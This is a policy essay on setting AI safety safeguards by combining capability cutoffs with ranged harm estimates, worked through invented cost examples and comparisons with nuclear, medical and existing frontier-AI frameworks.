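Fixed requirements work best when engineers know what to test. They can check a hull at a given depth, or show that an aircraft can still climb after an engine fails at the worst moment during take-off. Touzet and colleagues argue that nobody can make a complete list of such tests for a general-purpose AI model. Fixed tests can miss dangers even in a nuclear power plant. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident involved a series of equipment failures and human errors that analysis based on fixed requirements had struggled to predict. Partly because of the accident, the nuclear industry came to rely more on probabilities.

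### The estimate behind a cutoff

The strongest reply to the argument from uncertainty is that a cutoff also rests on a risk estimate, but one that nobody has written down. If a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would prevent half the harm from a model's misuse, it is worth having when that harm exceeds $100 million a year. A developer that applies it only above a certain test score is acting as if models below that score do less than $100 million of harm a year. Writing the estimate down would let other people challenge it. Setting a safety margin requires a similar judgement about how much extra caution is worthwhile.

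*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that companies already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model.

This is a good argument for explaining a cutoff in terms of harm, but it doesn't show that a developer should recalculate the harm before every decision. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, treat such rules as methods for making decisions rather than definitions of what is right. A developer can use a simple cutoff because the evidence is poor or time is short, and still accept that the cutoff is wrong if it leads to too much harm.

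Engineers and regulators usually combine fixed requirements with risk estimates. Touzet and colleagues found this mixture in all five fields they examined: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. Doorn and Hansson, in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two approaches are complementary, and that probabilities are particularly useful for setting priorities and judging how well safety measures work. The NRC insists that its safety goals are "goals" and not limits. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria for nuclear risk.

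### When a safeguard is cheap

Risk estimates won't necessarily support people who think AI companies are too cautious. Based on the osteopenia trials, estimating zoledronate's benefit can justify treating more women than the T-score cutoff does, because the drug is cheap and doses are infrequent.

AI safeguards could follow the same pattern. The extra computing needed for Anthropic's classifiers fell by about 96% between two generations. If computing were the only drawback and both generations worked equally well, the action level would fall by the same proportion. A developer might then have good reason to use the classifiers on models well below its capability threshold. In reality the action level would fall by less, because the classifiers also block some legitimate requests.

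The safeguard also has to reduce harm. Alendronate made bones denser in women with osteopenia, but in the main analysis it did not reduce diagnosed fractures. A filter's success at blocking test requests is a similarly indirect measure of whether it reduces harm, since attackers may get the same help from another model.

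## Writing a rule that uses both a threshold and a risk estimate

A developer can use a capability cutoff to decide when to assess a model, and an estimate of harm to decide which safeguards the model needs. American doctors do something similar when they run FRAX for a patient with osteopenia. Writing such a rule for AI takes nine steps:

1. Name the harm and its unit.
2. Set a low capability cutoff that starts an assessment.
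3. Fix the test conditions.
4. Estimate the harm, with a range, for each release condition.
5. Fix the action level.
6. Decide what happens when the range straddles the action level.
7. List events that trigger safeguards without an estimate.
8. Set dates for review and conditions for easing safeguards.
9. Name an outside checker.

The developer should settle all of this before testing the model. Only the figures in step 4 have to wait for the results.

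### Naming the harm

A developer should measure harm in a unit it can compare with the cost of prevention. Dollars a year work well for fraud. For an engineered disease, a developer could count deaths or convert them into dollars. Conversion puts different threats on one scale, but people will dispute the dollar value of a life, which is partly why Anterola and colleagues count casualties. A developer that counts deaths still has to decide how much to spend on preventing one. It may also need a separate figure for the chance of a single very large disaster, which a yearly average can hide.

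Nobody has a good way to estimate the harm from automated AI research, so Anterola and colleagues measure the pace of progress instead. A developer would cross their threshold if its models improved at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months, which produces as much extra progress as doubling the pace for a year. By their calculation, Claude Mythos Preview improved about 2.7 times as fast as the trend, which is below the threshold. The trend has to come from a fixed period, for the same reason that Anthropic compares its models with those of 2023.

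If the definition is too vague, people will disagree about whether the same case meets it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), six developers in this industry group had adopted nearly the same threshold for help with biological weapons. But their thresholds used words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", so each developer had to judge how much help was enough to meet its threshold.

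### Setting a low cutoff

A low cutoff is usually better because a high one may leave a dangerous model unassessed. A low cutoff leads to some unnecessary assessments, but these take only testing and staff time. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using the biological threshold mainly to prompt further assessment or safeguards, since a model's advice doesn't provide a laboratory or dangerous materials.

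Developers have begun to add earlier cutoffs. In 2025, Google DeepMind already had an "alert threshold" to warn that a model might be near a critical level of ability. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, these levels trigger assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic concedes in its policy that earlier or more measurable thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible for automated research.

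The cutoff can be something other than a test score. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code of practice that covers severe risks, has developers run light tests at trigger points they choose, which can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development or who has access. A template from METR for less advanced developers also starts with light preliminary tests.

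Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, suggests testing for precursors, which are smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Testing for them would give earlier warning, and they could be easier to measure. But experts may not agree on a list, and an international standard usually takes about three years to develop. Pistillo replies that companies could start with the precursors they agree on.

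The rule should also set a deadline for the assessment and state who can use the model until the assessment is finished. Otherwise a slow assessment becomes a reason to release the model without safeguards. The cutoff is too high if the first model to cross it already needs safeguards that are not ready. It is probably too low if repeated assessments find negligible harm. A developer could occasionally do a full assessment of a model below the cutoff to find out what the cutoff misses.

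### Fixing the test conditions

For the simulated network attack, Anterola and colleagues would fix the token budget at 100 million and have testers register the number of attempts in advance. They would also track the ability to find software flaws separately from the ability to complete an attack, because the two improve at different rates. A real attacker may use more tokens than the testers did, so a developer can apply the cutoff using the standard test, then estimate harm using a test with a larger token budget.

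The number of tests should depend on the cost of a mistake. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a developer should release a model only if:

chance that it is unsafe × cost of releasing an unsafe model ≤ chance that it is safe × cost of a needless delay

Suppose that releasing an unsafe model costs 100 times as much as a needless delay, and that before testing the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The tests then have to bring the odds that it is unsafe down to 1 to 100. The number of tests this takes, all without a failure, depends on how rare the harmful behaviour is:

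| Rate of harmful behaviour | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

According to the paper, running 915 tests is well within reach of current practice, but running 92,097 is not. For very rare failures, a developer therefore has to rely on other protection, such as limiting access and monitoring use.

If another team repeats the tests under the same conditions and gets a very different result, the conditions were not specific enough. The conditions are also not fixed if a developer keeps adding attempts until it likes the result.

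### Estimating harm for each release condition

Take an invented model that has crossed the cutoff. A safeguard would remove 90% of the harm from its misuse and cost $100 million a year in each setting, including the burden on legitimate users. Vetted access causes 10% as much harm as public access, and internal use causes 1% as much:

| Release condition | Yearly harm without the safeguard | Yearly harm the safeguard prevents |
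|---|---|---|
| Public access | $2 billion ($200 million to $20 billion) | $1.8 billion ($180 million to $18 billion) |
| Vetted access | $200 million ($20 million to $2 billion) | $180 million ($18 million to $1.8 billion) |
| Internal use | $20 million ($2 million to $200 million) | $18 million ($1.8 million to $180 million) |

A rule that triggered the safeguard at a fixed score would require it in all three settings or in none, because the model's score is the same in each. If the score is above the cutoff, the developer spends $100 million safeguarding internal use to prevent about $18 million of harm. If the score is below it, the public version goes without a safeguard that would have prevented about $1.8 billion of harm.

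A single figure for each setting would be simpler than a range, but it could mislead. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation accepts an AI system because its risk score of 0.18 is below the limit of 0.25. If the true score could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.40, the system might be well over the limit.

The European Commission's code allows risk estimates in numbers or words. One of its examples combines a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. Estimates in words are easier to defend when there is little evidence, but a developer can't directly compare "moderate" harm with the cost of a $100 million safeguard.

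For some threats, including biological weapons, nobody can yet produce a credible range for the risk. The developer then has to let the capability cutoff trigger safeguards directly, as under a pure score rule, and keep looking for better evidence. Where estimates exist, the developer should compare them with later ones. If new estimates often fall outside the old ranges, the old ranges were too narrow.

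### Fixing the action level

The action-level formula gives the yearly harm at which the safeguard becomes worth its cost:

action level = $100 million ÷ 0.9 = $111 million

The developer has to fix this figure before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could choose one that gives the answer it wants. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the same point about the EU code, under which developers can't adjust their risk limits just before a release. The developer can still correct the cost of the safeguard if it turns out to be wrong, but it should publish the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change.

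A developer can use the action level to decide whether a safeguard is worth having, but needs a separate limit on the remaining harm to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. Suppose this limit is $1 billion a year. With the safeguard, public access would cause about $200 million of harm a year, but the top of the range is $2 billion. To keep even the top of the range within the limit, the safeguard would have to remove 95% of the harm. The developer could instead restrict the model to vetted users, which would leave at most $200 million of harm with the existing safeguard.

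*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends setting performance requirements for safeguards in this way and explaining in advance why they would keep the remaining risk within the limit. It criticises OpenAI for linking the two only loosely, and for letting the amount of risk it accepts depend on other companies. The clearest sign that this step has failed is a developer raising its limit soon after a model exceeds it.

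### When the range straddles the action level

The estimate clearly supports the safeguard for public access, because even the lowest figure for the harm prevented exceeds the $100 million cost. For vetted access and internal use, the cost falls inside the range, so it is unclear whether the safeguard is worth it. Developers often face this kind of doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several developers either had early warnings from their tests or could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

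The developer could go by the bottom, the middle or the top of the range:

| Apply the safeguard if the cost is below | Public access | Vetted access | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest estimate of harm prevented | Yes | No | No |
| The central estimate | Yes | Yes | No |
| The highest estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Using the lowest risk estimate avoids wasting money on safeguards, but it rewards developers for studying a risk less, because a wider range has a lower bottom and so triggers fewer safeguards. Using the highest estimate encourages research, because narrowing the range can remove the need for a safeguard. But if the range is wide enough, almost any model will need one. Using the central estimate avoids both problems but doesn't account for how bad the harm could be.

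A better rule is to compare the worst result of each possible mistake:

| Release condition | Largest net loss from leaving the safeguard out | Largest net loss from adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | $1.7 billion | $82 million |
| Internal use | $80 million | $98.2 million |

If harm from vetted access is at the top of its range, the safeguard would prevent $1.8 billion of harm for $100 million, so leaving it out loses $1.7 billion. If harm is at the bottom, the safeguard would prevent only $18 million, so adding it loses $82 million. The developer should therefore add the safeguard for vetted access. For internal use, the two losses are similar, but adding the safeguard risks the slightly larger one.

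This rule uses only the ends of the range, which are usually the least reliable figures, so the developer should also check the average. Suppose the harm has a 90% chance of falling within the range and follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that are usually moderate but occasionally enormous. The average is about 2.7 times the central estimate. The safeguard would prevent an average of about $480 million of harm from vetted access and $48 million from internal use, which leads to the same decisions as the rule. If the two methods disagreed, the developer should use the safeguard until better evidence was available, provided the safeguard would be easy to remove later.

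The rule should be stricter when the harm is irreversible. If internal use could let someone steal the model's weights, the developer should act on the highest risk estimate, even if that wastes money, because no later safeguard could undo the theft.

A decision made under this much doubt should have an expiry date. On the same assumptions, knowing the true harm from internal use would be worth about $16 million a year, because there is an 11% chance that the safeguard would be worthwhile. A $2 million study that greatly narrowed the range would be worth much more than it cost. This step has failed if the decision expires and nobody has collected any evidence.

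Published proposals mostly favour caution here. Pistillo wants developers to strengthen safeguards, or stop, if they are not confident enough that a model is safe. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose sorting AI systems into three tiers of access. A system with unproven safeguards could be moved to a stricter tier until its developer supplied the evidence. Anterola and colleagues sketch a rule for biological weapons that would use the 90th percentile of simulated results.

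That choice could have changed the result for Claude Opus 4.5. In Anthropic's trials of how much its models helped experts with biological protocols, Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97. The threshold, fixed in advance, was 2. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and the results had no confidence intervals. Any realistic range around 1.97 would include 2, so a rule that used the top of the range would have treated Opus 4.5 as over the threshold.

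### Repeating the example with a cheaper safeguard

Suppose the developer finds a way to provide the same protection for less:

| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Public access | Vetted access | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Clearly worthwhile | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| $10 million | Clearly worthwhile | Clearly worthwhile | Uncertain |
| $1 million | Clearly worthwhile | Clearly worthwhile | Clearly worthwhile |

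If the safeguard costs $10 million, only internal use is still in doubt. Leaving the safeguard out of internal use could lose $170 million, while adding it could waste at most $8.2 million, so the developer should add it. If the safeguard costs $1 million, it is worthwhile even at the low end of every range.

A simple capability cutoff would then work as well as the risk estimate, because the right decision is the same in all three settings. Making a safeguard cheaper can therefore settle whether to use it, even when years of research on the risk might not settle it.

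### Triggers that need no estimate

Like a past hip fracture, a good trigger for AI safeguards should be easy to confirm and usually mean a high risk. Examples include the theft of a model's weights, a confirmed attack in which the model gave important help, and the discovery that a filter was switched off for some users.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that, when uncertainty is high, certain capabilities, patterns of incidents or signs of misuse should automatically trigger responses such as stricter access, an independent review, more human oversight or suspension. Automatic responses are quick, and people under pressure to keep a model on sale can't argue their way out of them. But a badly written trigger can shut down a useful model because of a minor bypass, so the rule should match each response to the seriousness of the event.

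Under the European Commission's code, developers also have to take account of serious incidents and near misses involving similar models, including competitors' models. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. These deadlines cover only reporting, so developers still have to set their own deadlines for acting. A developer's list of incidents that trigger safeguards is too vague if staff spend the first days of an emergency debating whether it qualifies.

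### Reviewing and easing safeguards

Reviews on fixed dates catch gradual changes that no single event would reveal. The European Commission's code requires developers to report again on each of their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and to review their whole framework at least every twelve months. Developers must also state what would invalidate their argument that a model is safe, and update the report if that happens. Anthropic has promised a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed publicly.

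The level for removing a safeguard should be lower than the level for adding it. If both were $111 million, a drop in the estimate from $115 million to $105 million would switch the safeguard off, even though the uncertainty in the estimate is far larger than $10 million. The developer could instead wait until the estimate had been below $55 million at two reviews in a row.

The developer also has to estimate the harm that would occur without the safeguard. A year without incidents doesn't show that a filter can be removed, because the filter may have prevented them, just as a year without a fracture doesn't show that a patient can stop her treatment. The developer could test whether the filter is still needed by first relaxing it for a small group of vetted users and monitoring the results.

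A review can fail by keeping safeguards in place for years after the evidence for them has gone, which is overtreatment. It can also fail by relaxing them without new evidence. When a developer does this just before a big launch, it suggests that commercial pressure decided the matter.

### Choosing an outside checker

Toh and Jain describe three options. Developers can classify their own systems, which is fast, but nobody verifies the result. Regulators can set legal thresholds, which have authority but are imprecise and slow to change. An independent body can certify each classification using published tests and the developer's evidence of safety. Toh and Jain prefer the independent body, though it would need enough money and skilled staff to keep up with new models.

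The checker needs access as well as independence. Anthropic's policy says reviewers should not depend entirely on work for AI developers. Under the European Commission's code, some outside evaluators can test the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

Someone should check the decision as well as the paperwork. Anthropic plans to commission a roughly annual review of whether it followed its own procedures, but that review won't cover whether the outcomes were good. In the invented example, a checker would repeat some of the tests, confirm that the developer set the $111 million level before it saw the results, and closely examine the top of each range. If the checker finds serious problems and nothing changes, the checker has too little power. Anterola and colleagues say outsiders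 could partly verify their cyber threshold today, but nobody has the authority to enforce it across companies.

### How published proposals compare

Each of these proposals has some parts of the combined rule:

| Proposal | What starts an assessment | What decides the safeguards | What happens when evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Trigger points such as time or compute | Capability tiers and an estimate of risk | The developer leaves a safety margin |
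| Google DeepMind | Tracked capability levels | Capability levels and a judgement of acceptable risk | Some safeguards start before a critical level |
| Anterola and colleagues, for cyberattacks | One completed simulated attack | The company's own risk assessment | Auditors measure how well safeguards work |
| Pistillo | Precursor skills and stages of development | An evidence-based argument that the model is safe | The developer adds safeguards or stops |
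| Toh and Jain | A classification by ability, autonomy, field and use | The strictest tier that any of the four indicates | The system can move up a tier |

The European Commission's code comes closest to the full procedure. Its main weakness is that the developer decides the size of the safety margin. It also bases the release decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than on what each further safeguard would cost and prevent. A developer could stop adding safeguards once the risk was acceptable, even if spending another $1 million on them would prevent $18 million of harm.

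Toh and Jain's rule is easier to apply because it needs no estimate of harm, and a good average score can't exempt a system from strict treatment. But the rule can be too strict. It would put a simple AI system that helps run a financial market in the top tier because of its field, even if the system could do little damage. The American rule for osteoporosis has the same problem when a woman with a low fracture risk qualifies for treatment on her T-score alone.

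A combined rule is slower than a plain threshold. When GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in April 2026, OpenAI classified it as High capability and responded with safeguards and a vetted-access programme. Anterola and colleagues think the threshold worked in this case. A developer using the combined rule could respond as quickly by applying standard safeguards as soon as a model crosses the cutoff. It could then use the risk estimate to decide whether to strengthen or relax them.

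### A checklist for an existing framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions for accountability and for updates in all 12 policies it compared, so their presence says little about how good a framework is. More useful questions are:

- Does the framework name each harm and say how to measure it?
- Does a cutoff start an assessment early enough to leave time to build safeguards?
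- Did the developer fix the test conditions and the number of attempts in advance?
- Does it give a range of harm for each release condition, or explain why it can't?
- Did it set the action level and the limit on remaining harm before seeing the results?
- Does it say what happens when the range includes either figure?
- Which events trigger safeguards without an estimate, and how quickly?
- When will the developer review its safeguards, and what evidence would let it relax them?
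- Can an independent checker see the evidence, publish a disagreement and get the decision changed?
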